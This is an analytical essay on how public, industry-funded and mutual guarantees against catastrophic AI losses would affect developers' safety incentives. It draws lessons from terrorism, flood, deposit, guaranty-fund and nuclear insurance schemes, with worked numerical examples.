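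Evidence from banking suggests that a written guarantee can reduce risk by limiting who is covered. In *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring* (2004), Reint Gropp and Jukka Vesala studied banks in the European Union, where some countries had explicit deposit insurance and others had left coverage vague. They found signs that explicit insurance reduced risk-taking because it credibly excluded creditors other than depositors, which gave those creditors reason to monitor the bank. The effect appeared only in smaller banks with low charter values and a sizeable share of this uninsured debt. It may not extend to a leading AI developer, which more closely resembles the largest banks, the ones a government would find hardest to abandon.

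There is also evidence that people respond to help they haven't been promised. Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?* (2018), found that homeowners bought less flood coverage after federal grants to disaster victims, though the number who bought insurance stayed about the same. The study measures insurance purchases, so it doesn't show that people took fewer precautions against floods.

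### How the terrorism programme works

The US terrorism insurance programme is an explicit public guarantee for insurers, who pay nothing for it in advance. They must offer terrorism cover to all their commercial customers, most of whom may decline it.

Suppose that an insurer collects $1 billion a year in premiums for the types of policy that the programme covers, and that an attack costs it $10 billion in claims. Under the terms in force since 2020:

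1. The Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism. The programme pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million.
2. The insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in those lines, or $200 million.
3. The government pays 80% of the remaining $9.8 billion, or $7.84 billion, and the insurer pays the other $1.96 billion. The shared layer ends when the industry's losses for the year reach $100 billion.
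4. The Treasury recovers money through surcharges on commercial policyholders across the country. For an attack of this size, it must collect 140% of what it paid, or about $11 billion. For much larger losses, some of the recovery is at its discretion.

So taxpayers would make a profit on this attack. But the insurer would pay only 20 cents of each dollar of claims above its deductible, the same share as if the government were never repaid. Policyholders everywhere would repay the government, including customers of more careful insurers.

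Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy", which is fair for the largest losses. For moderate losses, the subsidy is that protection is free before an attack and somebody else pays most of the bill afterwards.

### Uptake and moral hazard under the terrorism programme

The market for terrorism insurance had almost vanished before Congress passed the guarantee in November 2002. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2010) reports that 45 states had let insurers exclude terrorism from corporate policies by early that year. The share of large firms with terrorism cover rose from 23% in the second quarter of 2003 to 45% in 2004 and 60% in 2006, then levelled off. These figures have no comparison group, and some firms might have bought cover again without federal help as the shock of the 2001 attacks faded. But private reinsurers had left the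 market, so the guarantee probably explains much of the recovery.

Data from 2007 give little support to the claim, made by defenders of the free guarantee, that firms would drop their terrorism cover if Washington charged for the guarantee, as Britain and France do. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues used that year's records from the insurance broker Marsh on 1,808 large American companies, 59% of which had terrorism cover. They estimate that a 10% rise in price would reduce the amount of terrorism cover by 2.4%, compared with 2.9% for ordinary property cover. If that relationship held for much larger changes, doubling the price would reduce terrorism cover by about 15%. The government could therefore have charged something for its guarantee and kept most of the benefit. A frontier AI developer might respond differently, since much of its cover would protect other people rather than its own buildings.

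The evidence of moral hazard concerns insurers. An insurer that covers many buildings in one district could go bankrupt after a single attack, so it would normally limit how much cover it sells there or charge more. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) compares how widely insurers spread their terrorism risks, which the government reinsures free of charge, with how widely they spread their property risks, which it doesn't reinsure. Insurers spread their terrorism risks much less widely. An insurer's liquidity (how easily it could raise cash) also had less effect on its supply of terrorism cover.

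The study describes its result as "tentative evidence for moral hazard". It compares two kinds of insurance, not terrorism insurance with and without a guarantee, and the two kinds differ in other ways. For example, demand for terrorism cover is highest in a few cities. In the Marsh data, 73% of firms in the New York area had it, and they paid more than twice the national price. Spreading risk also protects the insurer without making an attack less likely, so the result provides little evidence about whether building owners took fewer precautions.

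For AI, the finding applies most directly to a guarantee given to insurers. With free federal reinsurance, an insurer would have less reason to limit how many of its customers relied on the same model, so a failure of that model would cost the government more. The insurer would also have less reason to press the model's developer about safety.

### Renewal in 2026

Congress created the terrorism programme as a three-year measure and has renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it for seven years, and the Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ on key thresholds, so the chambers still had to agree on one version (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate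 differences await resolution*).

The reported changes to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program are small. ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) reports that the House bill would raise the minimum damage for an attack to qualify from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. The bill would also require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it has begun deciding whether to certify an attack, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). Neither change would charge insurers in advance or reward them for spreading their risks.

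An insurance lobbyist quoted by Hemenway praised the programme for "operating at virtually no cost to taxpayers". It has never paid a claim, because no attack has triggered it, but that doesn't mean the promise was worth nothing to the insurers who received it. Michel-Kerjan, in *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing*, credits the programme with making terrorism insurance widely available and affordable, but warns that nobody knows how insurers or politicians would react to another very large loss.

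### Flood insurance and the politics of prices

The National Flood Insurance Program has charged premiums since 1968, and its history shows how hard it can be for a government to keep premiums in line with risk. From the start, many owners of buildings that predated their area's first flood map paid less than their risk warranted. In 2003, Manns's *Insuring Against Terror?* cited flood insurance as a public programme "rife with moral hazards".

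Congress voted in 2012 to phase out many of the discounts. Owners complained about steep increases, and within 20 months Congress had repealed or slowed much of the reform.

Premiums couldn't cover losses in the worst years, so the programme borrowed from the Treasury after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and again after later storms. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt in 2017, leaving more than $20 billion. The programme was supposed to pay its way in most years, but low premiums helped make it dependent on taxpayers.

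In October 2021 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the programme, began pricing each property separately. The old rates depended mainly on a building's flood zone and elevation. The new ones also reflect its distance from water, the cost of rebuilding it and the risk of several kinds of flood. Owners can lower the full price by raising the building or moving its machinery to a higher floor.

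Federal law limits increases in federal flood insurance premiums to 18% a year for most homes. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *FEMA's New Rate-Setting Methodology Improves Actuarial Soundness* (2023) that the median premium was $689 at the end of 2022 and would have to reach $1,288 to reflect the full risk. Only about a third of policyholders paid the full price. The office expected most of the others to reach it by 2037 and estimated the total shortfall until then at $27 billion. Ten states sued to stop FEMA's new rates in 2023.

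A cap on annual premium increases can reduce the reward for lowering risk, as well as the premium itself. Suppose a homeowner pays $1,000 for flood insurance, the full price is $3,000, and raising the house would cut the full price to $2,000. If the premium rises 18% a year, the owner pays $1,180 next year and $1,939 in the fourth year, whether or not the house is raised. The work doesn't reduce the premium until the fifth year. If the government phased in an AI premium this way, a developer would have the same reason to postpone precautions, and frontier AI changes a lot in four years.

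The auditors suggested that Congress use separate, means-tested payments to help owners who can't afford the full price. These payments would appear in the federal budget and, like the fixed discount in the earlier example, would not change the slope of the premium.

The effect of the new prices on safety is harder to measure. They affect premiums and sales first, and the number of policies fell from about 5 million in 2021 to about 4.7 million by early 2025. An owner who leaves the programme no longer has a premium to reduce by making the home safer. Katherine Wagner's *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (2022) found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones had bought cover even at the older, subsidised rates, when premiums were only about two-thirds of expected claims. If people turn down insurance at that price, a government that wants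 premiums to change behaviour will probably have to make the insurance compulsory.

Flood insurance is also an imperfect guide to AI because most of the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people other than the developer. A homeowner without insurance still loses the house in a flood and so has some reason to protect it.

### Does it matter whose money it is?

In the simple model, a dollar of funding has the same effect on care whether it comes from taxpayers or industry. The best-known empirical challenge to this is *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002), by Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache. They related banking crises in 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 to whether each country had explicit deposit insurance and how that insurance was designed.

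Explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where governments had deregulated interest rates and institutions were weak. The harm was greater when the insurance covered more, when the scheme had a fund, and when the government, rather than the banks, ran it.

The result for funds only appears to contradict the model. A "funded" scheme here collects money before banks fail, while an unfunded one collects it afterwards. Banks may supply the money in both cases, so the comparison doesn't separate public money from private.

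The timing of funding could affect how closely others monitor a firm. Depositors have less reason to check how their bank is run if they know the money to repay them has already been set aside, while banks that will be billed when a rival fails have more reason to watch it. The simple model omits both effects because it considers only the firm's own costs. For AI, a developer's customers and lenders would be in the depositors' position.

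The result for government management fits the history of flood insurance. A plausible explanation, which the study doesn't prove, is that officials who run a guarantee answer to politicians, who hear from the firms that pay the premiums, while banks that run their own scheme lose money if they undercharge a risky member. But governments may also be more likely to take charge where banks are already fragile, and statistical controls can't fully correct for that with only 61 countries. Premiums that varied with risk were also uncommon in those years, so the study can't show whether a steep premium would have offset the harm.

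A later study, *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu, 2014), found that banks with generous deposit insurance were riskier before the 2008 financial crisis but safer during it, probably because insured depositors had less reason to panic. A guarantee against AI losses might similarly keep businesses from abandoning AI after a disaster, which would limit the economic damage but wouldn't make the disaster less likely.

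The evidence suggests that funding guarantees with public money does little direct harm to safety but makes it harder to keep prices accurate. If a government undercharges five AI developers, each saves a large and visible sum, while the cost is spread across millions of taxpayers who may not notice it until there is a catastrophe. If an industry pool undercharges one developer, the other four have the knowledge and the motive to object.

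Who sets the premium for a guarantee may matter more than who pays the claims, because politicians can underprice even a guarantee that industry funds. Congress barred the US deposit insurance fund from charging most banks for a decade, even though banks had supplied the fund's money.

Federal budget rules make undercharging easier. Since 1990, the budget has recorded the expected long-term cost of a loan guarantee when the government issues it, but it generally records insurance only as cash goes in and out. In the earlier example, a free guarantee above a $50 billion retention has an expected cost of $900 million a year. Cash accounting would show no cost until a catastrophe occurred. Congress could require the budget to record the expected cost of an AI guarantee each year, which would at least make the subsidy visible.

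### AI proposals that use public money

Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, proposes a government-backed scheme modelled on the nuclear one. Her examples include risk-management tools in health care and autonomous vehicles, so the scheme would cover far more than frontier developers. She argues that the usual methods of pricing insurance don't work for AI damage, and she combines her own pricing model with government oversight. A single price for a whole type of technology, such as self-driving cars, would affect how much developers deploy it but not how much care they take.

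In CSIS's scheme, the federal government pays only after the private share and the industry pool. CSIS doesn't specify a charge for the federal layer, so a developer wouldn't save money on that layer by improving safety. The developer's financial stake in safety would come only from the private share and the industry pool.

That stake could be small. Suppose a developer bears the first $500 million of losses and a fifth of a $30 billion levy, and nothing more. It would lose $6.5 billion in a catastrophe, compared with $50 billion if it had no guarantee and expected no rescue. In the example, $6.5 billion is too little to make it spend anything on safety. Having federal money cover only the losses above those amounts protects the Treasury from moderate losses. But giving the developer a reason to spend on safety also requires a retention much closer to what it can afford, or a federal premium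 that rises with its risk.

CSIS's aims may also conflict with such a premium. It describes AI insurance as a form of industrial policy and points to China, which is building a national risk-reserve system to speed up the use of AI. CSIS believes that insurance can both speed adoption and improve safety, and it might if prices are accurate. But a government that offers a guarantee mainly to encourage a technology always has a reason to keep the premium low.

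The order of the proposal's steps creates a similar problem. CSIS wants incident data and a national map of uninsured AI losses first, because it thinks Congress can't size the guarantee responsibly without them. This makes sense for setting a premium, but until the guarantee takes effect, developers keep any expectation of a bailout they already have without paying for it.

Congress might also wait too long. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a guarantee modelled on the terrorism programme could cover the largest AI losses but has the weakest near-term political prospects, because no widespread AI loss has yet forced governments and insurers to act. If Congress acts only after a catastrophe, it will be under pressure to restore cover quickly, as it was in 2002, when it created a terrorism programme that still charges nothing in advance.

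A law would also have to define what counts as an AI catastrophe. CSIS recommends that it specify the kind of model failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies it. As a warning, CSIS cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers disputed a claim of about $1.4 billion from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because their policies excluded acts of war. The parties settled in January 2024. The definition also affects how careful developers are, because if an official can decide after the event whether the guarantee applies, developers will guess beforehand whether they are covered, much as they now guess whether they would be bailed out.

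Trout and colleagues outline the same three layers as CSIS but ask for more in return for the public layer. They suggest that the government could demand security measures, transparency and premium contributions, and spend the contributions on programmes that manage disruption from AI. They don't specify how the contributions would vary between developers. One possibility is a compulsory fee for each training run, as in Trout's own earlier plan.

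Their most useful suggestion for pricing is that the government share summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, such as tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. No private insurer could run these tests. If the government also used the scores to set its own premium, a developer could pay less for the federal layer by making its model less useful to attackers. The developer would need to learn enough about its score to know what to fix, which may be difficult when the tests are secret.

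## Guarantees paid for by the industry

If developers have to pay for a rival's catastrophes, they have a reason to care how safe that rival is. Four rivals could each lose billions, and their engineers could recognise a careless training run. An industry guarantee might therefore raise safety spending even if every developer paid the same charge.

This works only if the rivals can see what the developer is doing and can make it change. Otherwise the charge costs the rivals money without changing the careless developer's incentives.

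### Shared residual liability

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, has developed this idea for AI. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that frontier developers jointly cover the damages that a responsible developer can't pay. His model is the state guaranty fund, through which American insurers pay the claims of a competitor that has failed. The plan has three steps:

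1. A court holds a developer liable for a catastrophe.
2. The developer pays until it has nothing left. This condition is the exhaustion threshold.
3. The other frontier developers pay the rest. Riskier ones pay larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power, parameter count and revenue from AI products.

Friedman leaves developers to work out how to reduce the risk they now share. He expects safety agreements, outside audits and more sharing of tools that keep models under control. At present, a developer that invents such a tool has little reason to develop it fully, because rivals can copy it without paying. If the developer had to help pay for its rivals' catastrophes, giving them the tool would lower its expected bill. Friedman would write an antitrust exemption into the statute to remove any doubt that rivals may cooperate on safety. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*,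 a shorter statement of the plan, he also suggests that developers could insure one another through a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms do.

One objection is that sharing the cost of a disaster makes each developer less careful. Friedman replies that the exhaustion threshold prevents most of this, because rivals pay only for damage that the responsible developer couldn't have paid for. He adds that developers with limited assets are already too careless, and that victims bear the cost. His plan would shift that cost to rivals, who he argues will press harder for safety if they see a developer becoming reckless. This is a good argument that rivals would want to intervene, but it doesn't show that they would be able to.

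Friedman doubts that rivals should always start paying only once the responsible developer has paid all it can. That developer might be close to a major safety breakthrough when it causes a disaster, and if the company failed, its staff and technology could pass to less scrupulous owners. He therefore considers having rivals start paying after the developer has paid a fixed sum or a percentage of what it can pay, or when a public authority decides they should. The developer might then have to repay them over time and lose access to government grants.

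Without the repayment rule, a fixed threshold of $20 billion would weaken a developer's incentives as much as the $20 billion retention did in the earlier example. Letting an authority choose the threshold after a disaster seems even riskier, because every leading developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough and might count on being spared.

The plan also depends on the courts. If they rarely hold developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges, rivals have little to fear.

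### Five developers with $50 billion each

Suppose five developers each have $50 billion and face the same risk curve as before. Each spends $161 million a year on safety and has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. If one developer causes a catastrophe, it pays $50 billion and its four rivals pay $200 billion between them, which leaves half of the damage unpaid.

The responsible developer loses $50 billion, as it would have without the plan, so it has no new reason of its own to spend more than $161 million on safety. But each rival now expects to pay $100 million a year for that developer's possible catastrophe. If the developer's risk fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, each rival's expected payment would fall by $50 million a year.

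Halving the risk would cost the developer another $69 million a year but reduce its expected losses by only $50 million, so it won't do this on its own. A single rival, which would also save $50 million, could pay the developer $20 million to halve the risk and still gain $30 million. The gains are larger if all five developers reach an agreement and enforce it.

| Arrangement | Safety spending per developer | Yearly risk per developer | Expected cost per developer |
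|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $161m | 0.2% | $261m |
| Sharing, but no influence over rivals | $161m | 0.2% | $661m |
| Sharing, with the best joint agreement | $322m | 0.04% | $422m |

The last column is the sum of safety spending, the developer's own expected losses and its expected payments for rivals, ignoring the small chance of two catastrophes in one year. The joint agreement cuts the risk by four-fifths. Safety spending is still below the $391 million that would be best for society, because the five developers together still can't pay for half of the harm.

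If the developers can't influence one another, the plan doesn't make them take more care. It still gives victims another $200 billion, and the higher cost discourages projects that do more harm than good. The $600 million model from the earlier example would no longer go ahead, because its developer would expect to pay $661 million.

The agreement in the last row would be hard to reach. If it cost $60 million a year to inspect one developer properly, no rival would pay that alone to save $50 million, although the four together would save $200 million. A developer would also gain as much as before from releasing a model ahead of its rivals, so it would have a reason to break the agreement secretly.

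Charging riskier rivals a larger share makes no difference after a $500 billion catastrophe. The responsible developer leaves $450 billion unpaid, more than twice its rivals' combined assets, so each rival pays everything it has, however safe it is.

A $150 billion loss leaves only $100 billion for the rivals to pay, or $25 billion each if shared equally. If one rival had half the risk score of the other three, it would pay about $14 billion and they would pay about $29 billion each. With a 0.2% yearly chance of such a loss at each of the other four developers, the lower score would save it about $86 million a year on average, more than the $69 million cost of halving a developer's risk. The saving shrinks for losses above $225 billion, when the riskier rivals run out of money, and disappears at $250 billion. It also depends on the score, so a formula based on size would reward developers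 for building smaller models.

Companies other than rivals could share the cost. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state bill from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would authorise joint and several liability across the AI value chain, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the companies that a court holds liable. A business that builds products on a model can influence the developer by switching to another supplier, which a rival can't do, but it probably understands the model less well than a rival would.

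### What happened when insurers guaranteed each other

State guaranty funds offer a test of Friedman's idea, since they have an exhaustion threshold and use industry money. When an insurer fails, most states bill the surviving insurers, up to a yearly limit, based on how much business they do in the state rather than how risky they are.

In *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found that insurers with outside shareholders moved into riskier investments after states passed laws creating guaranty funds, while mutuals did not. This fits the prediction that a fund makes insurers riskier because policyholders stop watching them better than it fits the competing prediction that a fund makes insurers safer because competitors start watching them. Shareholders gain from such gambles for the same reason as the bank owners in the earlier example. A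 mutual's owners are its policyholders, so they have less to gain.

Moral hazard can therefore persist even with an exhaustion threshold. The firm still stands to lose what it did before, but customers who used to worry about being paid no longer have that reason to be cautious. This should matter less for AI, because many victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers.

Insurers also had weak reasons to monitor one another. A typical state has hundreds of insurers, so each pays only a small part of the cost when another fails. In many states, the remaining insurers could also pass most of their levies on to taxpayers by deducting them from their premium taxes. If an insurer deducts a fifth of its levy each year for five years, starting a year after it pays, the deductions are worth about 87% of the levy at 5% interest.

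In *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem Associated with Government Guarantees* (1997), Elijah Brewer, Thomas Mondschean and Philip Strahan used differences in these tax rules to study life insurers. They found that insurers held riskier assets where taxpayers bore the cost of failures than where other insurers did. This is some of the most direct evidence that who funds a guarantee affects risk even when prices are flat. States with tax deductions may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they regulated insurers, so funding may not explain the whole gap.

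The two studies are compatible, because industry funding can produce less risk than public funding but more than having no guarantee at all. If AI developers could deduct a levy from their taxes, the guarantee it paid for would be mostly publicly funded.

### Banks that could close each other

Several American states ran bank guarantee schemes before the Civil War, with sharply different results. The economic historian Charles Calomiris compares them in *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?* (1990).

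New York created its Safety Fund in 1829. Each member bank paid 0.5% of its capital a year until it had contributed 3%. Because this capped its liability, a bank had little reason to worry about what other members were doing. Eleven members failed between 1840 and 1842, and their debts overwhelmed the fund. Michigan copied New York's law in 1836, and its scheme collapsed within a few years.

In schemes that began in Indiana in 1834, Ohio in 1845 and Iowa in 1858, banks instead guaranteed one another's notes or debts without a fixed limit. They also sent representatives to a board that could inspect a member, restrict its lending and close it. No member bank in Indiana failed in about 30 years, despite the national panics of 1837 and 1857.

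Calomiris attributes the difference to three features: the banks had a lot to lose, there were few enough of them for each to gain from watching the others, and they had the power to act on what they saw. The guarantees that eight states set up between 1908 and 1917 lacked all three. They relied on limited levies on hundreds of small banks, and all had collapsed by 1930.

The comparison covers only a handful of states, and Indiana's banks had another reason to be careful, because they would have lost valuable state privileges if they failed. Still, the pattern fits the calculation for the five developers. The developers resemble Indiana's banks in number and in how much each would have to pay. But Friedman's plan doesn't give them a board that could stop a member from releasing a model, so they would have to agree to set up such a board themselves.

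### How the nuclear scheme works

The guarantee for nuclear plants began with public money. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, the U.S. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that accident victims would be compensated and to keep the cost of insuring against potential liability from preventing the industry's development. Operators of large reactors bought the $60 million of private insurance then available, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The government charged operators $30 a year per megawatt of heat output for this guarantee, or $90,000 a year for a 3,000-megawatt reactor.

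Congress decided in 1975 to replace the federal guarantee with levies collected from the industry after an accident. Operators would owe up to $5 million for each of their large reactors after an accident at any large reactor. The federal guarantee shrank as new reactors joined, and it ended for large reactors in 1982. Congress raised the maximum levy to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and tied later increases to inflation.

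A large accident today would draw on these sources in order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. This cover costs about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, by the figures in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.)
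2. Every large reactor owes an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million each, in instalments of no more than $24.7 million a year. The 95 reactors in the pool would raise about $15 billion.
3. A 5% surcharge on the levies can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress decides whether anybody pays for damage above that.

Friedman's plan would have difficulty where courts rarely find anybody liable. The nuclear scheme largely avoids this problem because operators must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

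The nuclear scheme has no exhaustion threshold. An operator whose reactor melts down pays the same levy as an operator that had no accident, and the law protects the rest of the responsible operator's assets from victims' claims. An owner of one reactor would pay about 1% of the total. CSIS's plan for AI follows this model, so a developer would have little to lose.

The pool also shrinks as members leave. The Congressional Research Service (2018) counted 102 reactors, each liable for up to $121.3 million. At that rate, today's 95 reactors would raise about $850 million less, but the levy has since risen by more than enough to make up the difference. A pool of five AI developers would be more vulnerable to departures. If two of them merged or left the business, the pool could lose tens of billions of dollars, and the others might be unable to pay more.

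Reactors with less than 100 megawatts of electrical capacity owe no levy, which encourages firms to stay below that threshold. The Congressional Research Service points out that this exempts a planned design with six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water, although together they would produce 462 megawatts. An AI levy based on the size of each model would have the same weakness if a developer could replace one large model with several smaller ones.

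### The value of the liability cap

No accident has yet cost enough to trigger the levies. Three Mile Island, where a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments, all from private insurance. The industry calls the scheme a success that costs taxpayers little, while critics call its cap on liability a subsidy. The critics cite the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which caused the public more than $90 billion in damage. The cap for a similar accident at three reactors on one American site would be $47.8 billion.

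Economists disagree widely about what the cap is worth. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that, after the 1988 changes, it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. They used the price of the private insurance layer to estimate the cost of covering larger accidents. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the figure at roughly $600,000. All three estimates depend on how likely accidents far larger than any the United States has had are to occur.

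The dispute matters for safety as well as for fairness. If the cap is worth $22 million a year to a reactor's owner, halving the risk of a very large accident would save the public about $11 million a year, none of which the owner would receive. If the cap is worth $600,000, the owner would miss out on only $300,000 a year, which would rarely change a decision about a reactor. Trout and colleagues point out that the scheme has brought the government a modest net revenue, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because there has not yet been an accident of the size that would produce the largest claims.

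### What made reactors safer

American reactors became much more reliable after Three Mile Island. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well operators run a plant, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one or fewer by the late 1990s. The levies probably contributed little, because much of the improvement came before 1988, while operators still owed at most $5 million per reactor.

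Even today's levies give an operator very little reason to make its own plant safer. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that triggers the full levy of $158 million per reactor. An owner of one reactor who halved that reactor's risk would save $7,900 a year in expected levies. If the whole industry halved its risk, each owner would save about $750,000 a year per reactor, which gives owners a modest reason to pay for joint inspections.

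The nuclear industry set up joint inspections in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires its members to join INPO, which inspects their plants and spreads good practice. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported in 2011 that utilities pay lower premiums for plants with better INPO ratings.

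NEIL's cover protects the owner's property more than the public. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL provides it. Three Mile Island's cleanup cost about $1 billion, far more than the payments to the public, so utilities would have had good reason to inspect each other's plants even if they had owed victims nothing.

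INPO has had real power over its members. In the late 1980s it warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about bad management at its Peach Bottom plant. When the company didn't respond, INPO took its warnings to the board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. But the NRC had already closed the plant after finding operators asleep on duty, so it is hard to say how much INPO could have done by itself. Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, who studied the industry's self-regulation, attribute INPO's influence to peer pressure, the fear that one accident would turn the public against every plant, and the constant threat of government action.

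Utilities also wanted their reactors to run without interruption because a closed reactor earns nothing. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied plants that changed hands when states deregulated electricity. The new owners kept more of the profit from each extra hour of operation. She found no sign that safety got worse, and some measures improved.

The nuclear record is therefore decent evidence that competitors can inspect each other effectively when a regulator backs them, but it is little evidence that levies alone would make them do so. An AI developer's commercial incentives may also differ from a utility's. The faults that cause reactor accidents often interrupt the reactor's output, whereas a model with a dangerous hidden ability can keep earning money until it causes a disaster.

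### A mutual for frontier developers

Trout's 2025 article on insurance as regulation proposes a way to create a similar arrangement for AI. The government would require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would bar them from using pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse. After talking with them, Trout reports that a few might cover several hundred million dollars, but probably not much more than $500 million, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Developers would then have to form a mutual. If they couldn't agree on one, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. Trout thinks this threat would get developers to cooperate.

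The mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that benefits all of them. Each member would have reason to support good inspections, since it would help pay for another member's disaster. Trout observes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators involve mutuals. Those cases are not a random sample, however. American Nuclear Insurers, which has outside owners, also inspects plants and adjusts its premiums. Specialist knowledge and having few, large customers may therefore matter as much as ownership.

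At the other extreme, Trout places the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. The oil industry pays for the fund, but a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout argues from theory that such funds create the worst moral hazard of any kind of insurance, and he would accept them only alongside strict regulation.

A $2 billion policy would pay 0.4% of a $500 billion loss. In the example, it would reduce what a developer has to lose from $50 billion to $48 billion and cut its safety spending by about $4 million. If the mutual inspected developers seriously and enforced one useful precaution, it could do much more good than the harm caused by that cut.

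*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and 36 co-authors, makes the mutual part of a larger scheme. Trout and colleagues would draw on insurers' expertise but don't expect insurers to supply most of the money. They suggest catastrophe bonds could provide some of it, and a version of Friedman's residual liability could make rivals pay when a developer goes bankrupt. They also argue that developers already share a kind of liability, because an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage all their reputations.

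### When rivals cooperate too well

Competitors who set safety standards together can also use them to limit competition. They might require tests that a new company can't afford, or agree to delay releases for commercial reasons while claiming to do so for safety. Trout suggests that regulating premiums could limit the abuse of monopoly power, but it wouldn't prevent members from using standards to keep others out. A public authority could review the standards, and an antitrust exemption could cover safety information but not prices or release dates.

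Members might also agree to do too little about safety. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does. Trout points out that a single insurer for the whole industry may avoid research that would raise this standard, since customers who fell below the new standard would become easier to sue. Developers that own their insurer would have the same incentive. Strict liability removes this incentive, because a developer is liable even if it followed common practice.

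Inspectors from one developer may be lenient with another if they expect that developer to inspect theirs later. In the example, this leniency hurts every developer because it raises expected levies. But the levies are uncertain and may be decades away, while a delayed release costs money immediately. INPO could turn to the NRC when a utility ignored its advice. An AI mutual would need similar support from a body with the legal power to stop a model's release.

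### When the whole industry is in trouble

The five developers would have $250 billion between them only if a catastrophe left their assets intact. After a large AI disaster, customers might leave every developer and investors might sell their shares in all of them. If the developers' assets fell by half, they could pay only $125 billion of a $500 billion loss. One flaw could also cause accidents at several developers at once if they used similar training methods or the same software, and they would then be unable to cover one another's losses.

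The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each nuclear operator to show every year that it could pay its levies, for example with a letter of credit, government securities in escrow, or enough cash flow to raise the money within three months (eCFR, *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*). If an operator still doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, claim its property as security for the debt and suspend its licence. Because the NRC can step in to pay, taxpayers back part of a scheme that the industry is supposed to fund.

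An AI guarantee could copy these rules, but $50 billion is much more than $158 million. A developer that had to keep that sum in safe assets couldn't spend it on chips or research. Paying in instalments would be easier, but at $5 billion a year a developer would need ten years, and victims would either wait or depend on a government loan.

The government might also waive the levies, for the same reasons it might rescue a developer. If developers expected this, they would have less reason to watch each other. Suppose each rival thought there was a 70% chance that the government would waive its levy. Halving one developer's risk would then save each rival $15 million a year instead of $50 million, so no rival acting alone would pay the $20 million needed to persuade that developer to change.

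## When a price changes what developers do

In the running example, the developer more than doubles its safety spending once its premium follows its risk. A real developer might respond little or not at all, even to a perfectly accurate premium, if it already has plenty to lose, expects to win in court, stays out of the scheme or cares more about beating a rival to market. The same could happen if it has no way to prevent the harm or already has to meet a strict safety rule.

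### Developers with a lot to lose

In 2025, Trout asked whether frontier developers would be judgment-proof against a liability of $20 billion, his rough estimate of the most cover commercial insurers could provide to one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere, with revenues of about $30 million and $100 million a year, would plausibly be judgment-proof. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because they might need investors to invest more after an accident. Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem, which surprised him because his earlier work had assumed it was.

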